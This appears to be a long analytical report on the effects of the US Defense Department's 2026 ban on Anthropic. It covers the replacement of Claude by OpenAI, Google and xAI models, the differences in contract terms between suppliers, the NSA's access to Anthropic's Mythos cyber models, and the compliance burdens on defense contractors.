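The 18-month figure became the best known, partly because it was misreported. Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026) attributed it to users inside the department. In the Reuters report, it came from Saunders, a contractor who had helped the military adopt AI chatbots. It was his upper estimate of how long certification could take, not of how long the whole department would need to remove Claude. Eighteen months would have been too long an estimate for that, since the department had reportedly stopped using Anthropic's products by early October, seven months after the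 designation.

Stanley's estimate is less precise but comes from an official with direct responsibility. The department was pursuing several replacement models, and if those still needed approval or installation, that could explain a delay before the transition started. His statement was about the forces fighting Iran, where an interruption would have been most dangerous. Other offices may have been able to start sooner.

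### Resistance among the staff

Reuters spoke to Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors, several anonymously because they had no permission to talk. Many considered Claude better than the alternatives. One IT contractor called it "the best" and complained that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. He said the department's career IT staff hated the order because they had finally made operators comfortable with AI.

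Some of the harm had already happened. One official said staff were in some cases using Microsoft Excel to do by hand what Claude had done for them, such as querying large datasets. This is better evidence of harm than a prediction about certification, though Reuters did not report how many people had gone back to spreadsheets or how much time they lost. Developers also faced losing the agents they had built.

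Others were putting off the change. A Pentagon technologist said some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still creating workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency, which Reuters did not name, also planned to delay, hoping the government and Anthropic would settle before the six-month deadline. A week later, Axios' *How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived* (2026) gave that hope some support, reporting that some government leaders privately wanted Anthropic's AI for both combat and cyber defense, and that people around Amodei were urging him to reopen the talks.

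Deliberate delay makes it harder to tell how difficult Claude is to replace. An office still using Claude in May may be unable to replace it, or may be waiting for the ban to end. Most staff seem to have obeyed. The official who described the return to Excel called the change wasteful but said people were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this".

### Was the ban to blame, or the earlier reliance on one supplier?

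Defenders of the department can argue that the ban only exposed an existing problem. Michael made this argument in September, saying that one of the mistakes, regardless of any dispute, was that "the Pentagon was solely reliant on one model", according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. He pointed out that the single model could just as well have fallen behind its rivals, leaving troops with a second-rate tool. One of the senior officials in the Reuters report similarly said that developers who missed Claude Code shouldn't rely on a single tool.

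Michael is right about the department's reliance on Claude. Defense One counted two large generative models on the classified networks in February, but only Claude was a frontier model. The department had signed agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI seven months earlier and had still not brought their best models into classified work. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that talks to bring them in became more urgent once officials began considering how to replace Claude. The department could have dropped Anthropic with much less trouble if it had already been running two or three approved models and people had tested workflows on each.

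The military's heavy reliance on Claude explains why the ban was so expensive, but the expense still resulted from the ban. The reliance was only a risk as long as Anthropic kept supplying Claude, which it was offering to do in February 2026. The department's removal order turned that risk into lost work. Officials knew about the reliance when they gave the order, as their remarks to Axios two weeks earlier show.

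The department was going to bring in rival models anyway, so the main burden added by the ban is rebuilding existing Claude workflows. Without the ban, the department could have left working prompts alone and tried the new models on new projects, or run them alongside Claude and compared the answers. The discarded agents and the hours spent in Excel are results of the ban.

How much the military lost depends on how good the substitutes were. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace expected some disruption but told Axios in early March that the technology was young enough for alternative systems to meet the military's overall AI goals. If he was right, most of the loss would last only about as long as it took to approve the other models and rebuild the workflows.

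## How well and how fast was Claude replaced?

The department took a little over seven months to replace Claude, if its October 2026 statement is right. That is longer than the six months Hegseth allowed, but far shorter than some contractors feared. The department has not published its test results, so it is harder to judge whether the new models do the work as well as Claude did.

### OpenAI's agreement

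OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day of the orders against Anthropic. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) cites a 6 February document, which the news site obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit, in which OpenAI and the government agreed to enlarge their 2025 prototype deal. The department was therefore expanding its work with OpenAI three weeks before it banned Anthropic, and would probably have continued without the ban.

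The next day, OpenAI quoted several clauses of the new agreement in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The clauses let the department use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", the condition Anthropic had refused. OpenAI nevertheless listed three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as those in a "social credit" system.

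OpenAI said its limits were easier to enforce than Anthropic's because they did not depend on contract language alone. Its models run only in the cloud, not on drones or other equipment in the field. OpenAI operates its own "safety stack", the filters and checks around a model. Some of its engineers have security clearances and work with the government. OpenAI can end the contract if the department breaks the terms.

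After widespread criticism that these terms were vague, OpenAI and the department added two clauses on 2 March. One bars anyone from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The other extends this to deliberate tracking with personal data bought commercially. OpenAI also said the department had promised not to let its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, use the service unless the two sides signed a new agreement.

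### How closely OpenAI's limits match Anthropic's

The two companies' limits cover nearly the same subjects, but OpenAI's depend much more on existing law and policy.

| | Anthropic's red lines | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans, even if it is lawful | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Weapons | No fully autonomous weapons | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |
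| Other automated decisions | Not covered | No high-stakes decisions that require a human's approval under the same rules |
| Means of enforcement | Mainly the contract, according to OpenAI | The contract, cloud-only use, OpenAI's own safety checks and cleared staff |

The weapons clause in OpenAI's contract forbids only what the rules already forbid. If department policy allowed a weapon to choose and attack targets by itself, the clause would not stop an OpenAI model from directing it. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so a looser policy adopted later would make no difference. That would be a useful protection, but it would not close the gaps in present law that worried Amodei. The published clauses also don't clearly support OpenAI's reading. They give an exact date for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but none of them rules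 out applying later changes to law or policy.

OpenAI also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, which a cloud-only service rules out. This is a good argument about a drone that has lost its radio link, but a weapon with a working link could still get its targets from a model in a data center.

The surveillance clauses come closer to what Anthropic wanted. They mention purchased data, which was Amodei's example, and taken literally they cover the deliberate surveillance of even one American. But former officials quoted in The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) thought the wording was too loose. One, who had worked on military AI, called the limit to intentional surveillance a "get out of jail free card". The government has long claimed a right to collect Americans' data as a by-product of spying on foreigners, and it could call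 this collection unintentional.

Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would consider it "surveillance" to compile dossiers on private citizens from government and commercial databases. He also doubted that the contract excludes the NSA, since that would keep OpenAI's models out of urgent intelligence work on Iran. Carson has ties to Anthropic, which partly funds a political action committee he co-founded.

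OpenAI did not help its case when its national security chief, Katrina Mulligan, wrote that the Pentagon had no legal authority to analyze commercially available data at scale. The Intercept points out that a declassified government report from 2022 describes the department collecting this kind of data. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, said OpenAI could clear up the matter only by releasing the contract.

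*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that in September the government released more than 400 pages on its deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, including part of OpenAI's contract, heavily redacted. That contract is the only one in the release that is for classified networks. The Intercept concluded that it ultimately allows any use the government considers legal.

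Anthropic's red lines would have applied even to uses the department's lawyers had approved. OpenAI mostly lets the law and the department determine which uses are allowed, but its safety stack can block a request, which a written prohibition can't do. The papers suggest that the department wanted to limit such blocking. One version of the contract describes special OpenAI models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates".

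OpenAI disputes that it ever accepted that phrase, saying it rejected the language in a draft and the department removed it. A Justice Department lawyer first told The Intercept that the document was the signed version, withdrew that confirmation hours later, and said days afterwards that it was not the final one. The corresponding passage in the agreement of 27 February is blacked out. The dispute matters for the quality of Claude's replacement as well as its safety, because a low refusal rate would make a model more useful to the military. OpenAI has said it will not supply models with their "guardrails off".

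### Google's terms and the agreements of 1 May

Google accepted weaker limits in late April. Under its contract, the AI system "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told The Decoder that this phrasing marks such uses as unwelcome but has no legal force, so the department could go ahead with them without breaching the contract. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, added that "appropriate human oversight" need not mean that a person reviews the choice of a target before the order to fire.

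The contract also denies Google "any right to control or veto" lawful operational decisions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. Tom's Hardware adds that Google must help change its safety settings and filters when the government asks. OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its own settings and filters. Google called its approach responsible and said it still opposed using AI for mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without human oversight.

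On 1 May the department announced agreements with a larger group of companies to put their AI on classified networks. Outlets such as DW counted seven companies because the morning's press release named only Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX. Hours later the office of Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, announced on X that Oracle had joined, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The official release, the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, now lists all eight.

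Only some of the eight companies offer a replacement for Claude. Google and OpenAI make frontier models, as does SpaceX, which had merged with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of Grok. Reflection, a start-up, develops open models, which customers can run on their own computers. Michael described Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as infrastructure companies. Oracle mainly supplies cloud services and databases, and NVIDIA is best known for the chips that run AI.

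All eight companies agreed to "lawful operational use". The announcement covers networks for secret data and the most highly classified systems, semi-officially called Impact Level 7. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were still settling their contracts at the time. The department did not say when the companies' models would be available or what it would pay. The announcement is therefore poor evidence that troops had a working substitute for Claude in May.

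### The tests with 25 "power users"

The department had started comparing models well before that. The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026), a Bloomberg report from late May, says tests began three days after Hegseth's post of 27 February. Some accounts date the news to June, perhaps because other outlets picked it up then. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026), dated 8 June, adds xAI to the OpenAI and Google models that Bloomberg named.

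A senior defense official told Bloomberg anonymously that the department had recruited 25 "power users", people who already used its AI tools heavily, from five military commands around the world to try the models. The official said they did this on a platform separate from Maven, to help the department learn which models they preferred and which best supported military operations.

The official reported that the models answered the same prompts differently and that users got better results when they adapted their prompts to each model. This fits the warnings that people would have to rewrite prompts made for Claude to suit its successors. The official also said that power users had objected less than the department expected, although some had thought they would prefer Anthropic.

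The tests could have provided the best evidence on quality, since experienced users were trying several models on military work. But only 25 people took part, and they may prefer a fast, pleasant model even if it makes more mistakes. Because the tests ran on a separate platform, they also can't show how well a model works with Maven's data and workflows. The official gave no scores or rankings and did not say whether the users tried Claude under the same conditions. The department said it might publish the final evaluation, but no results are public.

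### From 90% to a complete stop

Some parts of the military stopped using Claude quickly. *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*, by Rozouvan and Barton, quotes Colonel Arlon Smith as saying on 20 March that the Marine Corps would not use Claude in Maven. Smith was describing a policy, though, and did not say how much the Marines had relied on Claude.

On 10 September Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved to other models. He said the department had moved all of the Maven and Palantir work "months ago" and would finish the rest by the end of the month, Vincent reported.

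The Russian business news site BFM.ru had already reported on 26 August, in *Пентагон попрощается с Anthropic к концу сентября* ("The Pentagon will say goodbye to Anthropic by the end of September"), that the department had removed 90% of Anthropic's products. Officials were probably repeating a round number, since two exact figures measuring the same thing would mean the department had made no progress in 15 days. The figure shows that most of the migration was over by late summer, but not how fast the last part was going.

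The BBC reported on 5 October that the department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products, but the BBC's sources said Claude was still in Maven about a week earlier. That seems to conflict with Michael's claim that all the Maven work had moved months before. Maven has many users in different commands, so one group may have kept Claude after most had stopped using it. Claude may also have remained installed after Palantir rebuilt the main workflows for its successors. Otherwise, either Michael or the BBC's sources were wrong. Michael was in charge of the department's technology and should have known, but he also had good reason to describe the change as finished.

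If the BBC's sources were right, the department was still using Claude about a month after Hegseth's six months ran out on 27 August, and nearly four weeks after the 2 September deadline in Kirsten Davies's first memo. That was just before the 29 September deadline in her second memo, which the department may have met. A delay of several weeks does not suggest serious trouble in a project that included systems used in a war.

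If the department's statement is correct, it also finished almost 11 months sooner than the 18-month warning implied, counting from 27 February. But that warning was about certifying a whole new system, and in Maven the department kept the system and changed the model inside it, which should take less time. The department also grants its own security approvals and can move a project ahead of others. Nobody outside the department knows whether its reviewers also checked less.

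Defense One reported a forecast in February that replacing Claude would take three months or longer, and that may have been nearly right. If Michael's "months ago" means June or July, Maven's users had other models three to five months after the orders. The longer forecast was that replacing everything Claude could do would take a year or more, and nobody can check that without knowing what the new models do well and badly.

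### Are the replacements as good?

Michael says the replacements are better. He told reporters that Maven users who had seen newer versions of ChatGPT "liked it a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both of them". An official told Axios in February that the rivals were behind, but he and Michael could both be right, since AI companies release new models every few months.

Michael's comparison also favors the department's decision because it set new versions of ChatGPT against the Claude that Maven users already knew, which may have predated the ban. A fairer comparison would use the newer Claude that they would probably have had by September without the ban. Michael gave no number of users and no measure of accuracy, and speed helps an analyst little if there are more errors to correct.

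One US official told Vincent that they could do in 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed GenAI.mil, the department's AI portal for unclassified work, which offered no way to connect other software, build agents or bring the model into an email inbox. Claude might have been nearly as slow to use under the same restrictions, so the difference in time is weak evidence about the quality of the models.

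The War Department describes GenAI.mil much more favorably. In a release on 1 May, it said that more than 1.3 million people had used the portal in five months and deployed "hundreds of thousands of agents", and that many tasks now took days instead of months. It gave no examples. The official who could not build agents in September may have had different permissions or meant something more capable by "agents". Neither account is good evidence of how well or how fast Claude was replaced, because the portal never offered Claude.

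When the department's portal opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, officials said that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow. The dispute stopped the plan for Claude, and DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* reports that the other two arrived only on 31 August. A person familiar with OpenAI's work said that ChatGPT was then running on version 5.4 of the company's Terra model, with the latest version, 5.6, due soon. The department therefore did not adopt every supplier's latest model as quickly as it adopted a new Gemini model, which took four days.

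As of early December 2026, there were no public test results, error rates or bills for the switch, or counts of how often the new models refuse military requests. The best evidence from users who lost Claude is still the complaints that Reuters collected in March, which came too early to show whether the problems lasted.

### Several suppliers instead of one

The department's main claim is that it now has a choice of models. On the day of the May announcement, Michael told CNBC that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", according to Breaking Defense. In September he said that the best model changes every month, perhaps every week. If users can choose ChatGPT for one task and Grok for another, the department can benefit from each company's improvements, and no single company can leave it without a working model.

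Open models could make the department even more independent, because a developer can't take back a copy that the department runs on its own computers. A company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off access or change how the model behaves. Michael called open models a new effort for the department. There is no public evidence yet that troops have used one for work that Claude did, or that any open model is good enough for that work.

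The ban is only partly responsible for this choice, because the department was already bringing in rival models and could have kept Claude alongside them. The ban probably added urgency, since tests began within days and the department could no longer postpone approving rival models for classified work. But the department also lost one of its original four AI suppliers, and until the end of August, the portal it offered its three million personnel had only Google's models.

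Smack and EdgeRunner, two small, young companies that build AI for the military, have reportedly moved through approval faster since the ban. Such firms could fill gaps that the large ones leave. For example, OpenAI won't put its models on devices in the field under its agreement, while EdgeRunner specializes in models that run on a soldier's own equipment without an internet connection. If approvals were slow only because of paperwork, the faster pace is a gain that will outlast the dispute. But a quick approval doesn't show that a product works, and nobody has published a comparison of either company's models with Claude.

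## Did the ban cut the military off from Anthropic's Mythos models?

The ban did not cut the whole military off from Mythos. The NSA, the Pentagon agency that intercepts foreign communications and helps protect secret networks, was reportedly using it in April 2026, seven weeks after the orders against Anthropic. The NSA's best-documented loss of access came in June, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models. Other parts of the military probably lost more access because of the ban, but there is little evidence about them.

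### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. It is a general-purpose model, but its programming skill makes it unusually good at finding vulnerabilities, the software flaws that let attackers break in. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found thousands of serious vulnerabilities within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security.

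Attackers could use the model as easily as defenders, so Anthropic did not offer it to the public. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave access to 11 partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model.

The best independent evidence of the model's abilities comes from *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the AI Security Institute, a British government body. The institute built a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which it thought would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The simulated network had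 no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos Preview would get into a well-defended system.

Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported on 5 May that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was matching the capabilities of this first version. About a week later, the AI Security Institute published results for a newer version of Mythos, which finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second simulation that no model had solved before. Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026) reported that the newer version outperformed GPT-5.5. If both reports are right, OpenAI had matched the April version but not its successor. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June and was offering Mythos 5.1 by October, so an organization that received only the Preview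 would soon have fallen behind.

### Why Mythos raised the price of the ban

In February the department could expect to replace Claude with a rival that did roughly the same work, even if not quite as well. But for several weeks after 7 April, Mythos had no equal at finding software flaws. Organizations with access could find and repair flaws in their own programs before an attacker found them, while those without it had to rely on slower methods.

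The delay matters because attackers will get similar tools. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said in April that other systems like Mythos would appear soon, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OMB’s examination of Mythos is ‘not giving access to anything to agencies’* (2026). Clark has a commercial interest, but the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, gave a similar warning on 22 June. The alliance expected frontier models to change cyber threats sharply within months by making both attackers and defenders faster.

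The department got some protection without using Mythos itself. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA all supply the military and were Glasswing partners. If Microsoft used Mythos to find a flaw in Windows and released a patch, military computers would get the patch too.

That would not help with programs written only for the military, or with a badly set up secret network. Outside companies generally can't see either, so someone the department trusts has to search them and needs permission to use the model there. The ban could therefore have hurt the department mainly in securing its own systems. It could also have hurt offensive work, because military hackers who want to enter a foreign network gain nothing from Microsoft's repairs, which may even close a way in that they were using.

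### How the NSA came to use it

In Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), published on 19 April, one source claimed that the NSA was among the Glasswing members Anthropic had not named publicly. Axios could not establish what the agency was doing with the model. The Pentagon and Anthropic declined to comment, and Reuters said in *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026) that it could not immediately verify the story.

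Other accounts have since supported the story. By late June, Defense One had its own sources on the NSA's use of Mythos, the Financial Times had described how that use was growing, and a senator had repeated what the agency's director told him about it.

The NSA may not have been defying the ban, since the phase-out had months left and a court had blocked one of the two designations. Axios' *White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* (2026) reported on 29 April that government agencies, including the Pentagon, could still use Anthropic's models while the lawsuits continued. But an agency phasing out a supplier would not normally start using that supplier's newest product. Glasswing may have made this easier, because members could get the model without an ordinary defense contract, which Anthropic could not hold at the time.

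Emil Michael addressed the apparent contradiction in a CNBC interview on 1 May. He said Anthropic remained a supply-chain risk but called Mythos "a separate national security moment". He said the whole government was dealing with it because the model was particularly good at finding and patching vulnerabilities and the department had to harden its networks. MT Newswires' *Pentagon Tech Chief Says Anthropic Still Supply Chain Risk, Mythos Separate Issue* (2026) confirms the date, and Stocktwits' *Pentagon CTO Calls Anthropic’s Mythos A ‘National Security Moment’* has the fullest version of his remarks.

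Michael's distinction makes sense if the department's main worry was depending on Anthropic in combat. If the company withdrew a tool that searches code for flaws, the search would stop, but troops in the field would lose nothing they were relying on that day. The distinction is harder to defend if the worry was sabotage, the danger Congress had in mind when it wrote the supply-chain risk rules, because a model that tests secret networks handles the information a saboteur would want.

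### From checking its own systems to offensive work

The NSA first used Mythos on its own systems and then to look for vulnerabilities in Microsoft's, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*. Citing the Financial Times, TechRepublic wrote that the agency had begun exploring the model for offensive operations, but that it was not publicly known whether the agency was using it in live operations.

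The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* relays the same Financial Times report in stronger terms, saying the NSA already uses the model for offensive cyber operations. TechRepublic's wording is safer, since The Decoder also leaves open whether Anthropic's staff were involved in active operations. About half a dozen Anthropic engineers were reportedly working at the NSA to adapt the model while Anthropic was suing the Pentagon, which oversees the agency.

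Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said in June that the head of the NSA, General Joshua Rudd, had said the model needed only hours to get into nearly all of "our classified systems". The Economist cited the remark, which caused a good deal of alarm online.

The Economist's defense editor then posted a correction from an unnamed US official, who said Warner had misunderstood Rudd, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). Mythos had been helping a red team, a group of authorized testers who attack an organization's systems to find weaknesses it can fix.

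The two accounts differ on how much the model broke into, and only people with clearances can settle that. In both, the NSA was using Mythos to test the government's own internal networks. An outside company's repairs are no substitute for this testing, and at least one part of the department was doing it despite the ban.

### What the rest of the department had

One of Axios' sources said in April that people were using Mythos more widely within the department, beyond the NSA. Axios did not name any other unit or say how many people used the model. A single anonymous remark is weak evidence that other units, such as the Navy's or the Army's network defenders, had it.

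There is better evidence that the military was missing improvements to ordinary Claude. On 29 April a source told Axios that the Pentagon was still using the model under its old terms of service and was not receiving the latest updates. Axios did not report whether Anthropic had stopped supplying them or the department had stopped accepting them. Either way, the military was still relying on an older version of Claude in highly sensitive systems, less than four months after Hegseth had asked for new models within 30 days of release. With a working contract, it would very probably have had the updates.

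The ban is a less certain explanation for any lack of access to Mythos itself, because Anthropic was rationing the model. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps protect government and critical infrastructure from hackers, is outside the department and was not the target of the Pentagon's designation. Yet Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported on 21 April that CISA did not have the model, although Anthropic had briefed it on what Mythos could do.

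CISA got full access to Mythos Preview only around 10 June, according to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The NSA had the model at least seven weeks earlier. Belonging to the department therefore did not determine whether an agency had Mythos in the spring, and a military unit without it might have had to wait even without the ban.

The comparison is imperfect. Trump had ordered civilian agencies to stop using Anthropic in February too, and cautious officials may have held back even after a judge blocked the order. CISA had also lost staff and capacity during the administration's first year. And rationing became a weaker explanation as Anthropic expanded Glasswing to about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries.

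### The White House's plan to work around the ban

While the Pentagon defended the ban in court, the White House was seeking access to Mythos. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported on 16 April that the White House and Anthropic were discussing federal use of the model. The next day Amodei met Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Both sides called the meeting productive, but Axios' sources expected the next steps to involve departments other than the Pentagon.

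The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies spend money and buy technology, told interested parties in an email seen by Nextgov/FCW that it was working with AI companies and the intelligence agencies on safeguards "before potentially releasing a modified version of the model to agencies". OMB had not yet decided whether to release it, and the email did not allow any agency to start using Mythos.

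By the end of April the plans had become more ambitious. Axios reported on the 29th that the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the supply-chain designation and adopt new Anthropic models, including Mythos. The White House invited companies to review possible wording, some of which could have reversed OMB's instruction not to use Anthropic. One source described the effort as a way to "save face and bring em back in". It was a sharp change for the White House, which had once considered an executive order against the company, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), published two days later.

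Even then, Axios' sources could not tell whether the guidance would end the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic or only help other agencies. Some officials thought the fight had become counterproductive, but important people at the Pentagon refused to give way. Any guidance would also have left the core disagreement over the red lines unresolved, since the White House could let agencies use Mythos without deciding what the military was allowed to use it for.

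The effort seems not to have helped the department. *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that on 10 June agencies were still asking for the model and for instructions on using it, and that the White House had remained silent. CISA, which got access at about that time, still lacked clear guidance a week later. It is unclear what became of the draft, but the designation was still in place in early September, when Michael wrote on X that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk (Milwaukee Sun, *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*).

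### The export controls of June

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which returned on 1 July (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Lawfare, October 2026). Trump told Axios (2026) that he had come to see Anthropic as a national security threat that month, but signaled that relations had since improved.

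Some NSA analysts learned on 19 June that they would lose Mythos, one person told Defense One. A second person said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under prior arrangements. The official who had corrected Warner said the red teams had lost the model altogether, because their permission to use it came through Project Glasswing.

These accounts are compatible if different groups within the NSA had the model on different terms. A red team that depended on membership in a company's preview program had little recourse when the program was disrupted. An ordinary contract might have given it firmer rights, at least to the older version, but the ban made such a contract very hard to sign. The ban may therefore have made the June interruption worse, but it did not cause it. The Commerce Department's action also affected customers with no connection to the military.

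### Access since July

The NSA's access after 1 July is less clear. On 18 August SecurityLab, a Russian cybersecurity news site, reported in a headline that the agency was secretly testing Mythos on Russian, Chinese, North Korean and Iranian networks. The site has no obvious inside knowledge of the NSA and may have been repeating a Western report. The headline is consistent with the offensive work that the Financial Times described in June, but it is not good enough evidence that the analysts who lost Mythos 5 had got it back.

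The NSA's deputy director said in late August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The agency had taken a leading role in a new voluntary testing program. According to Lawfare, an executive order in June had called for companies to let the government see top models up to 30 days before release.

That program could give the NSA an early look at a new Mythos model despite the ban. But testing a model for dangers is different from having it available every day to search military software. The deputy director did not say which companies were taking part, and officials would not disclose details, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026).

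An appeals court upheld one of the designations on 25 September (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026), and in early October the department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Taken literally, this means the NSA had given up Mythos as well. But the statement may have referred only to the products the phase-out was meant to remove, such as Claude in the Maven Smart System. Davies could also grant exemptions, and a model used to test secret networks would have been an obvious candidate. Neither she nor the NSA has said publicly whether the agency has one.

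Meanwhile, Anthropic was making Mythos easier for others to get. On 6 October it opened a larger program, with three levels of access, that let security professionals apply to use its most capable models, including Mythos 5.1. Existing Glasswing members were to move into a level called Specialized Access. A company that wanted to check its own software could now apply for a newer and better model than the one that had caused excitement in April, while the department's stated policy was to use nothing from Anthropic.

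The company still talks to the government about security. On 5 December, *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* said that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that both companies had told the US government first. Three days earlier, the NSA had urged the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to newer standards, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, December 2026). The timing suggests that the companies' warning had reached the NSA, but the warning would not have let the agency use the models.

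### Which losses the ban explains

The ban did little to limit the NSA's access to Mythos between April and August. The agency was among the first few dozen organizations to receive Mythos Preview, ahead of the country's civilian cyber defense agency, and Anthropic's engineers helped it use the model. It probably could not have started much sooner without the ban. The NSA lost access in June for a different reason. If the ban has cut the agency off from Mythos at all, it has done so only since October, and that depends on whether the department's statement covered the NSA.

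The military's other commands and offices probably lost more. Only one anonymous remark suggests that they had Mythos at all. In April and May they might have gone without it even if there had been no ban, as CISA did. From July, when Anthropic's newest models were back on the market and far more organizations could get them, the ban is the most likely reason a military unit would not have one. Without the ban, the department would have been a large existing customer with urgent security needs, and Anthropic had said in April that it was ready to help the government with this kind of work.

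Two things limited the damage. The NSA helps secure the military's most sensitive networks, so weaknesses it found with Mythos could be repaired even where nobody else was allowed to use the model. The department also had access to OpenAI's models, the best of which was close to Mythos by May. But that model could help only where it was installed, and at the end of August the department's unclassified AI portal was still running an OpenAI model older than GPT-5.5.

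The most likely gap is therefore in the many less prominent military software systems, such as those for supplies, maintenance and personnel, which the NSA's testers may never reach. The harm depends on how many serious flaws Mythos would have found there that the department's other tools missed, and the department has published no comparison.

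## How did the ban affect contractors and other AI suppliers?

The ban required defense contractors to find Claude in their products, replace it and certify that it was gone. The instructions for doing so often conflicted. Nobody has published the total cost, and the department may pay part of it. Other AI companies kept signing agreements with the department, so there is little evidence that the ban drove suppliers away, though it gave them a reason to keep their disagreements private.

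### Hegseth's post and the formal notice

Taken literally, Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity" with Anthropic meant that a company making boots for the Army could not pay for Claude to answer its customers' emails. *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) notes that the order would also have affected Amazon and Google, which are defense contractors and two of Anthropic's biggest investors. In the same guide, Alan Rozenshtein, the former Justice Department lawyer, called the wording on commercial activity "flatly illegal."

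Congress imposed a similar restriction in a 2019 defense law. Its "Huawei ban" stops contractors from using certain telecommunications equipment, even in work unrelated to the government. But as the law firm Venable explains in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns*, Congress explicitly authorized that ban, while no comparable law clearly supported Hegseth's.

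Legally, the formal letter of 4 March only excluded Anthropic as a contractor or subcontractor from purchases for national security systems, which include intelligence, military command and weapons systems, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Amodei reassured customers that the vast majority of them would not be affected, because the letter covered only work done directly for the department. Government lawyers later confirmed in court that contractors would not lose defense work for using Anthropic's products elsewhere, according to A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*.

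Amodei's reassurance was incomplete because he discussed only Section 3252. The department had also designated Anthropic under FASCSA, which applies much more broadly to information technology in the department's contracts. The standard FASCSA contract clause forbids using a designated company's products "as part of the performance" of the work, even if the government never receives them. The government agreed that a contractor could use Claude Code to write software for a national security system without violating the Section 3252 designation, but A&O Shearman warned that a strict reading of FASCSA might forbid it.

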